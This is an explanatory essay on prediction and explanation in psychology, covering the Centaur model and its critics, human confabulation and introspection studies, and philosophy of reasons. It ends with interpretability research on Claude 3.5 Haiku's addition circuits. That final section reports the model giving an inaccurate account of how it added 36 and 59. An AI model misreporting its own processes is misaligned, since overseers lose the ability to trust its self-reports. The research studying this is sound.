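Psychologists also have to choose between accurate models and ones they can understand, since a model that predicts what people do may show little about why. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, recommended putting prediction first in many cases. They complained that psychologists had built intricate theories of what causes behaviour but rarely tested whether those theories could predict how new people would behave.

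### Overfitting

Researchers fit a model by choosing the numbers that bring it closest to their data. Some patterns in those data are accidental, and a model that fits these too will do worse on new people. Statisticians call this overfitting. In one of Yarkoni and Westfall's examples, a researcher uses 20 weak predictors to predict an outcome in 50 people. On average, the fitted model will seem to explain 45 per cent of the variation, but it will explain only 2 per cent in a new group. With 200 people and five stronger predictors, the figures are 32 and 30 per cent, so the gap almost disappears.

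Researchers can also overfit by hand through p-hacking, in which they try several analyses and report the one that gave an interesting result. Yarkoni and Westfall cite a demonstration that moderate flexibility in choosing analyses can raise the false positive rate above 60 per cent. Testing a model on data not used to build it guards against both kinds of overfitting.

Overfitting also means that the truest model is not always the best predictor. Here is an invented example. Suppose that

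y = βx + noise,

where x has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. A researcher who estimates β from n people will get it slightly wrong, which adds about σ²/n to the average squared error of her predictions. If she leaves x out, she adds β² instead. The model without x is false, but it predicts better whenever β² is less than σ²/n. With β = 0.1, σ = 1 and 50 people, leaving x out adds 0.01 and including it adds 0.02. With 200 people, including it adds only 0.005, and the true model wins.

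Yarkoni and Westfall expect a focus on prediction to improve explanations in the long run, but one of their examples shows how little a successful prediction can explain. Researchers used brain scans, genes and behaviour at age 14 to predict which of 692 adolescents would be binge drinkers at 16. They were right up to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for guessing, and asking the adolescents whether they smoked would have worked almost as well. Smoking can help predict drinking without necessarily causing it, just as L-DOPA's side effects can help predict relief without necessarily causing it. Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns against using models built for prediction to explain things without considering what their builders gave up. Such models are often deliberately unrealistic, to prevent overfitting, or too complex to interpret.

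### Ten million choices

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to predict behaviour across psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They collected the results of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its outcome. They used this collection, which they named Psych-101, to train Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total. Training took about five days on a single processor.

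If a model gives probability p to the choice that a person actually made, its score for that choice is

−ln p,

so lower is better. A model that is certain and right scores 0, and one that gives even odds on two options scores 0.69. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the untrained Llama and with 14 existing models, most of them built by psychologists for one kind of task.

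| Test | Centaur | Llama | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task, extra option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none suitable |

A score of 0.44 means that a model typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the person made, and a score of 0.56 means about 57 per cent. Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the existing models did in all but one experiment. In the test with a new story, participants flew on magic carpets instead of the spaceships in Psych-101. The test with an extra option used a game called Maggie's farm, in which people choose repeatedly between three sources of reward. The most similar game in the training data had two. Psych-101 contained no experiments on logical reasoning.

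The comparison is somewhat unfair to the existing models. Psychologists usually fit such a model separately to each person, but this comparison used one set of parameter values for everyone. For Maggie's farm, those values came from the game with two options. The results therefore show that Centaur transfers better to new people and new tasks, which is what Yarkoni and Westfall wanted from a model, but they don't show that its account of any one task is closer to the truth.

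### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

In these tests, Centaur was always given the person's real choices up to that point. Letting it make every choice itself is a harder test, as an example with a simple rule illustrates. Suppose someone picks the left-hand option 52 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and picks the right-hand one for the remaining 48 trials. A rule that gives a 95 per cent chance of repeating the last choice is badly wrong only once, at the switch, and its average score after the first trial is an excellent 0.08. But if the rule makes the choices, it switches at random about five times in 100 trials, regardless of the rewards.

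Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make choices itself. In the horizon task, where people choose between two options and have to balance trying the less familiar one against taking the better one so far, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. In another experiment, it predicted the moves of players in simple games. It was right 64 per cent of the time for human players and 35 per cent for artificial ones, and people had also predicted human players better than artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition.

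Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In their version of the task with a switch, one option paid off 80 per cent of the time for 50 trials and 20 per cent afterwards, while the other did the reverse. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but adapted to the switch less well when it made its own choices. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not.

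That last finding seems to contradict the *Nature* paper, but the two groups summarised the behaviour differently, so both may be right. Still, Binz and colleagues suggest that psychologists could try out experiments on Centaur before running them on people, and Centaur would be a poor substitute for them if it missed the effect a task was designed to measure.

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested whether Centaur would behave in ways no person could. It recalled up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and gave reaction times of a millisecond when instructed to. They conclude in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that it lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind. Lengthening a list is an intervention, so the result bears on whether Centaur explains human memory. A model that predicts people's answers on short lists but can also recall lists far too long for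 people has not captured why people remember what they do.

### The instruction test

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses its instructions at all. They took four tasks on which it predicted people especially well and made three altered versions of each. In one they removed the instructions, in another they removed everything except the choices, and in the third they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. (The order appears as "Please choose option A" in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) They reasoned that a model that understood the order would always answer J.

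Centaur did not do so. It still predicted people's choices better than the existing models on all four tasks when given the false order or no instructions, and on two tasks when given only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

The false order is weaker evidence than it looks. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, and the text after the order still showed that the participant often did something other than press J. A good predictor should learn from this that the participant isn't following the order. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence, because it shows that some of Centaur's advantage doesn't depend on knowing the task. But Centaur did best with the original text on every task, so it was also using the rest of the text. Chris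 Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the test does not refute the wider programme but shifts the burden of proof.

Later experiments suggest that the task matters more than Liu and Ding allowed. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. They kept the layout of the text but replaced what the participants had seen and the results of their choices with generic wording. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. The unfamiliar wording may itself have disrupted the predictions, so the figure probably overstates how much the models normally rely on those details. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models needed only past choices.

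Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur on nine studies of how programmers read code, a task very different from anything in Psych-101. Centaur's predictions were closer to the programmers' answers than Llama's were. Centaur also gained more than Llama from information about the task and relied less on earlier answers.

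It is less certain whether such models generalise well. Oh and Gobet found that a model with under a billion weights could match a 70-billion-weight one on new people in familiar experiments. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, larger models did clearly better. All fourteen of their models trained on human choices beat the best model without such training in familiar experiments, but only three did in the new ones. Centaur may do better, since it is five times the size of their largest model, but success on new people is a poor guide to success on new experiments.

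### Whether prediction supplies a theory

Bowers and his colleagues say that even if Centaur passed all these tests, it would be unclear what anyone had learned about the mind, because a successful prediction is not yet an explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) give the most specific version of this complaint in *Not Even Wrong*, which calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. They compare it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-running attempts to write a single program whose parts correspond to parts of the mind, such as short-term memory. Both programs rule out memories of events that get easier to recall as time passes, and better memory for longer lists. Centaur could probably learn either pattern from suitable data, so the fact that people show neither gives it no support.

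There is also evidence that models can closely match human choices without being trained on them. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the task that used spaceships and carpets. Without special training on the task, some matched people about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues infer that many different mechanisms can produce the same choices, just as birds and aeroplanes fly by different means. They call it an "ascription fallacy" to credit a machine with the human mechanism because its output resembles a human's.

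Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition and say the next step is to turn it into that theory. They did not respond when Live Science asked about Liu and Ding's results, but their *Nature* paper contains a partial answer to the charge that prediction teaches us nothing. They used Centaur to find what a readable model was missing.

Binz and colleagues' example was an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product good (1) or bad (0). Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people take the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7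 on the AIC, a measure of misfit on which lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the formula missed some of what was predictable in people's choices.

They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting the ratings and following the best expert. The new formula, which anyone can read, scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

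Suppose that product A has the ratings 1, 0, 0, 0, starting with the most reliable expert, and product B has 0, 1, 1, 0. Counting gives A one point and B two. To follow the best expert, Binz and colleagues weight the ratings by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which gives A one point and B 0.75. If w is the weight on following the expert, and the model averages the two scores, then A gets 1 and B gets

0.75w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 1.25w.

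The model favours A when w is above 0.8, whereas the strict rule always favours B.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb instead of weighing all the ratings. But a weighted average of the two rules' scores equals a single sum of the experts' ratings with fixed weights of 1, 1 − w/2, 1 − 3w/4 and 1 − 7w/8. Someone who weighed all the ratings that way would make the same choices. The good fit is evidence against the original study's weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but it can't show whether people combined two rules or weighed all the ratings.

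Even so, Centaur was useful here without explaining anything. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. A theory that predicts much less than the estimate has left something out. Oh and Gobet trust the estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The critics assume that a psychologist who can predict behaviour still has something to find out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is sometimes read as denying this for beliefs and desires. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we calculate its behaviour from the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set without knowing what is inside. From the intentional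 stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. A player can anticipate many of a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, whereas nobody could beat it by calculating the currents in its circuits.

In a 1981 essay, "True Believers", Dennett claimed that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. But he thought the strategy's success needs explaining. Part of his explanation was that evolution has shaped people to believe mostly what is true and to want mostly what is good for them. The rest would have to describe the machinery in the brain that makes this possible, which successful predictions don't reveal.

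Dennett also didn't think that perfect prediction guarantees understanding. He imagined Martians who use physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares. If they don't realise that the broker could have placed the same order with different movements, and that the market would have reacted the same way, they have missed a real pattern. Psychologists who had only Centaur's predictions might be in a similar position. The formula for the two products, whatever its exact interpretation, shows which changes in the ratings would change the choice.

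Dennett's test also applies to Centaur itself. Someone who assumed that it understood Liu and Ding's order and wanted to obey would have wrongly expected J every time, and someone who assumed that it had a human memory would have been wrong about the 256 digits. Expecting Centaur to continue a record as the participant probably would is more accurate, but that is closer to the design stance, because it relies on what Binz and colleagues trained the model to do.

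The standard objection to Dennett's view comes from Ned Block. In 1981 he described a machine that holds an hour-long conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table. Its programmers have filled the table with sensible answers to anything anyone could say in that time. The intentional stance would work as well on this machine as on a person. Yet Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

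Dennett's answer was that nobody could build the table, because there are far too many possible conversations. The numbers are impossible even for a simple laboratory game. If a player has two options and each choice either pays or doesn't, every trial can go in four ways, and 100 trials can go in

4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰

ways. That is about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Psych-101 contains about ten million choices, so Centaur can't be looking up most of the histories it meets. For Dennett, anything that copes with so many situations must have a more compact way of keeping track of what matters, and that is something researchers can look for.

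Block can reply that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the table. If Dennett's claim is about what a belief is, a merely possible counterexample is enough, and Block seems right about that. Two systems could behave identically and still need completely different explanations of how they do it. Dennett's answer is more convincing as a point about evidence, since a real system that passes a demanding enough test is very unlikely to be a table. But many shortcuts are much smaller than a table. The rule that repeats the last choice takes one line to write, and it predicts people well until the rewards change.

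## How people explain their own choices

Psychologists can also ask someone why she made a choice, which they cannot do with a record of choices like Centaur's. Most people answer immediately and confidently, and in everyday life we usually believe them. To test whether we should, experimenters have set up choices whose causes they partly know, then compared those causes with the reasons people give.

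### Stockings, word pairs and a job applicant

The best-known case comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

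In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, learning a related pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

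Some of the students may have been right about why they chose as they did. If the rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, and we can't tell from the experiment which ones. Even a student influenced by the words had to have heard of Tide to name it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the hidden influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient, so that another factor did matter more.

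They proposed that people asked to explain a choice judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories that most people in their culture share, rather than consulting a memory of how they made it. If so, an outsider should be able to explain the choice equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee at her interview. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and judged how much each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how such facts would affect such ratings.

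| Rating | Participants' reports and the actual effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic results ought to count, and the outsiders were just as accurate there (a correlation of 0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is not evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an outsider's. This is in effect a test for privileged access, meaning knowledge of oneself that an outsider with the same external evidence would lack. Researchers can apply it to language models too.

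### A divided brain and a switched photograph

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found more dramatic errors in people treated for epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. After this operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right half of the brain. That half controls the left hand but in most people can't produce speech.

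Gazzaniga described his most famous test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient a snow scene on the left and a bird's foot on the right, then asked him to point to matching pictures. His left hand chose a shovel, for the snow, and his right hand chose a chicken. When they asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that produced this answer had received no information about the snow.

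A patient known as P.S. could read with the right half of his brain as well as the left. *A little history goes a long way*, a history of consciousness research, reports that he stood when experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to the right half. When they asked him why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own behaviour, made up without access to its cause.

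These results come from a few patients with unusual brains, and the two halves may not be as isolated as Gazzaniga's account suggests. *Visual integration across fixation* cites growing evidence that such patients can detect and locate things anywhere in view and say so. But someone can know something appeared on the left without knowing it was snow, so this evidence doesn't support the story about the chicken shed.

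In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found confabulation in people with no brain injury. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when counting swaps they claimed afterwards to have noticed. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike.

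Some of the reasons participants gave cannot have been true. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Other reasons still reflected the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations of real and false choices equally confident, detailed and emotional.

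Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants were simply too polite to object. The effect also occurs with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched jams and teas, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers missed at least half of the switches.

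Johansson and colleagues' results show that true and false explanations can sound alike, so we can't use confidence or detail to tell them apart. The results don't show how many ordinary explanations are false, so they don't establish the radical interpretation the researchers mention, that confabulation is normal and truthful reporting must be proved. The trick also tests memory, not just self-knowledge. Someone who has forgotten which face she picked, and trusts the experimenter, can only look at the photograph in her hand and say what is attractive about it.

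### When people get it right

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to work out when people's reports of their own thinking are reliable. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. An experimenter should therefore ask people to think aloud as they work, or ask for specific memories immediately afterwards. People may answer wrongly when she asks about something they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer.

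In one of their examples, a boy had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. The experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, and he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a wrong description. A better method produced better reports in an experiment by the psychologist DeNike. Participants wrote down their thoughts while the experimenter rewarded certain responses, and their behaviour changed on the same trial in which they first wrote down a correct idea of what earned the reward.

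On this account, the shoppers who chose stockings could not report the effect of position because they had been attending to the fabric. But in 2014 the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks objected that position may have affected the choice through the shoppers' judgements of quality. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that people looked at the stockings from left to right and put off choosing. Suppose a shopper switches to each new pair that seems at least as good as the last. She is comparing quality throughout, and position matters only because it determines the order in which she sees the pairs.

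*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint, that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes and then blame introspection for missing the causes. This is a fair defence of a shopper who says she was looking for the best quality, but not of her false claim that the items' position didn't affect her choice.

Critics also reanalysed the results about the job applicant, objected to the statistical tests, and found evidence that participants did have some access to their own judgements. One problem is that the correlations in the table compare group averages. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody could tell how she would have rated the applicant without the spilled coffee, or whether she knew this herself.

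Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, avoided this problem by having each person make 100 choices. Participants chose between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby, and the researchers varied these from one choice to the next. The simplest model of such choices gives each option a value

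V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + w₉a₉,

where the a's are the attributes and the w's are the weights the person puts on them, and predicts that she will take the option with the higher value. The researchers also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. They worked out each person's weights from her choices and compared these with the weights she reported afterwards.

The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. These averages are slightly inflated because about half of those choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without those people, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Senior academics were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32.

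Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each outsider all the choices one participant had made, and paid for accurate guesses about the weights. For homes, the correlation was about 0.63 for outsiders and 0.80 for participants. For films, it was about 0.32 for outsiders and 0.57 for participants. This was a harder test than the original, in which the outsiders had only a short description to go on.

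The participants may have known something about themselves that the outsiders did not, for instance that they hate small rooms, and inferred their weights from that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few people would call it introspection if you learned that you were angry by seeing your face in a mirror. Morris and colleagues think such inferences are unlikely to explain the participants' whole advantage, though they accept that they have not ruled this out. Their reasons are that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that outsiders did no better with participants whose backgrounds resembled their own.

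The conditions also favoured accuracy. The experimenters had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and a table listed the relevant attributes, so nobody had to discover an influence that wasn't on it. Accuracy still ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Only 35 to 47 per cent of people correctly identified which combination of shortcuts they had used, though about 17 per cent would have done so by guessing.

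A student thesis by Farber (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about food choices. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 people gave the top rank to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, barely more than the one in nine expected from guessing. But each person made only 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, which is very little data for estimating how much each attribute mattered to them. Some of the mismatch could therefore come from errors in these estimates rather than errors in self-knowledge.

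The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. People can often report how much they cared about features they were deliberately comparing. They are much worse at detecting influences they weren't attending to, and they don't reliably notice the difference between the two cases.

### Reasons and causes

So far, a self-explanation has counted as correct if it names what influenced the choice. But when we ask someone "Why did you do that?", we usually want to know, more specifically, the person's reason for acting. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question, in this sense, applies. Someone standing on your hosepipe, for example, might reject the question by saying that she didn't know she was doing it.

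Some true answers give a cause rather than a reason. In one of Anscombe's examples, somebody knocks a cup off a table and explains that a face at the window made her jump. The face caused the movement, but she didn't see it as a reason for breaking a cup. Position was likewise a cause of the shoppers' choices but not a reason for them, since nobody thinks stockings are better for lying on the right. A shopper who mentions the fabric may be answering Anscombe's question, about what she saw in the stockings, while Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know why she took that pair rather than an identical one.

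Anscombe thought that reasons explain an action by showing what the person was trying to do. She describes a man working a pump handle. He moves his arm to pump poisoned water into a house, and he pumps the water to kill the people inside. Each answer to "why?" describes the same movement as part of a larger action. He doesn't have to observe himself to know what he is doing, and Anscombe did not think his answers were hypotheses about what caused his arm to move.

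In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson objected that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, I may want to warm the room and believe that closing the window will warm it, but close the window only to shut out the noise.

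Suppose that P.S. really had been stiff. He would then have had a good reason to stand up, but that reason would not explain why he stood, because the flashed command would still have made him do it. Davidson concluded that a reason explains an action only if the person acted *because* of it, and that the most plausible reading of "because" is causal. He challenged those who disagreed to say what else could distinguish the reason someone acted on from the other reasons she had.

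Some of Davidson's opponents, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued that causes require laws, and that there is no law that everyone who wants a warmer room closes the window. Davidson replied that we can know that one event caused another without knowing a law that covers them. For example, we can be sure that a stone broke a window, though we could not state precisely which throws break which panes.

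A desire and a belief can cause what someone does without being the reason they did it, as Davidson later showed. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused the rope to slide, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. This is a serious gap in his theory of action, but it doesn't weaken his argument that a reason with no influence on what someone did cannot explain it.

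### A good reason that made no difference

A manager called Magda interviews two electricians for a job, first Ben and then Ada. Ada has ten years' experience and Ben has four, but they are otherwise equally qualified. Magda hires Ada and sincerely says she did so because Ada has more experience. Her colleagues look at the two applications and agree.

Now suppose that we could repeat the interviews with only the order or the experience changed, and that Magda would choose as follows.

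| | Ada comes last | Ben comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Ada has more experience | Ada | Ben |
| Ben has more experience | Ada | Ben |

If Magda had acted on the reason she gave, she would have hired Ada in both cases in the top row and Ben in both cases in the bottom row. Instead, her choice changes only with the order. Ada's experience justifies hiring her, and might explain why she got the job rather than an apprentice, but it isn't why Magda preferred her to Ben. Nobody could discover this from the actual interviews, because they took place under the conditions in the top left-hand cell, where both explanations lead to the same choice.

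Justifying a choice means showing that there were good enough reasons for it, and Magda's colleagues could judge that from the applications alone. Explaining it requires knowing which reasons led her to make it. Her colleagues' agreement is therefore good evidence that Ada was a sensible choice, but almost no evidence that Magda chose her because of her experience. They would probably have suggested the same reason if Magda had said nothing, just as the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study gave much the same answers as the participants.

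In practice, we can't rerun Magda's afternoon. We could find out whether order affects managers in general by randomly varying it for many of them, but that would not tell us whether it affected this decision. To learn about Magda herself, we would need to study many of her decisions, as in the experiment with homes and films, and assume that she makes them all in much the same way. Even then, changing one factor could mislead us if another produced the same decision in its place, as can happen in a neural network.

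### The person and the parts of the brain

A neuroscientist might say that none of these reasons really explains what Magda did, because her neurons alone caused it. A distinction in Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969) helps with this objection. Explanations at the personal level concern what a person wants, feels, believes and does, while those at the subpersonal level concern the parts of the brain and body that make this possible.

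Dennett's main example was pain. If you ask someone why she snatched her hand from a hot stove, she can say that it hurt. If you ask how she knew that it hurt, she has nothing to add, because she didn't work it out from anything else. A physiologist can describe the signals that travel from the skin to the spinal cord and back to the muscles, but he has then changed the subject from the person to her nervous system, no part of which is itself in pain.

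People often describe the split-brain experiments in a way that blurs this distinction. Gazzaniga attributes the stories to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain, and writes that this half makes up explanations. Taken literally, this treats half a brain as a second person. A safer description is that the patient gave the explanation, and that he could give only this kind because the parts of his brain that produce speech had no information about the snow. We need both the fact about the patient and the fact about his brain to understand his mistake.

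The distinction also limits what we can fairly expect of a self-explanation. Someone who chose a house for its size can be right about that without knowing how her neurons compared the sizes. Morris and colleagues think it unlikely that their participants could have reported such details. Nisbett and Wilson's critics complained that they had never defined the "mental processes" people supposedly can't report. If the term covers what happens between neurons, their conclusion is true but unsurprising. The experiment with homes and films is evidence against the more sweeping versions of that conclusion if the term instead means what someone took into account.

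Even with Dennett's distinction, some findings about the brain can contradict personal explanations. If P.S. says that he stood up to stretch, a list of the muscles and nerves involved is compatible with his answer, since anyone who stands up to stretch uses them. But the discovery that he stood because of a command flashed to one half of his brain contradicts his answer, because he would have got up whether or not he wanted to stretch.

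## What a language model did and what it said it did

The experimenters knew why P.S. had stood up because they had flashed the command themselves. Researchers can plant a cause in a language model in the same way, and they can also search the network for the cause of an answer. They then compare that cause with the model's self-explanation, its account of why it did something. A self-explanation is faithful to the degree that it states what produced the behaviour.

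### Two routes to 95

Researchers at Anthropic compared how a language model did a sum with how it said it did it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel.

The pathway for size uses features that respond to approximate numbers, such as "something near 36" and "something near 60". Together these activate a feature for sums near 92. The pathway for the last digit combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, whatever their size, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart and anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

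The last-digit pathway depends on features for particular pairs of digits, which work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, explain why the model can't go straight from two numbers to their sum. Suppose that a feature adds a contribution u from the first number to a contribution v from the second, and is active when the total is above zero. To detect sums of 5, it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

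u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0.

Adding these together and regrouping gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A step must come between reading the numbers and representing their sum, and the table provides it.

The model also used the same table entry in texts that contain no visible sum. In a list of scientific references, the feature for 6 and 9 was active after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

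The researchers also asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the different wording had not made it switch to the school method.

The reply is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But the tens digit came from the rough estimate rather than a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were correct, whereas its explanations imitate the ones people had written in its training text. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly seemed to explain their choices with theories that most people around them shared.

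### How an attribution graph is made and checked

The evidence for the two pathways comes from an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced which others as the model produced a single output. The graph describes the model only indirectly, because Ameisen and colleagues considered the model's own neurons too hard to interpret and trained a substitute for them. They trained it to reproduce the output of each layer of neurons while keeping as few features active as possible. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a time, and its reconstructions have an error of 21.7 per cent.

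Errors of this size add up from layer to layer. For a smaller model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back what the substitute missed, as unexplained "error" terms. They also copy the original model's attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another. These changes guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

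The next step is to calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The influences on t add up to its total input. If three features have activations of 2, 1 and 4, and their weights to t are 3, −1 and 0.5, they contribute 6, −1 and 2, for a total input of 7. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A program removes the features that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers label and group the remaining features by hand.

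So far the graph is a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by reversing the sign of a group of features in Haiku itself and seeing what else changed. Reversing the last-digit features for either number shut down the last-digit pathway but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. This is good evidence that the pathways are largely separate.

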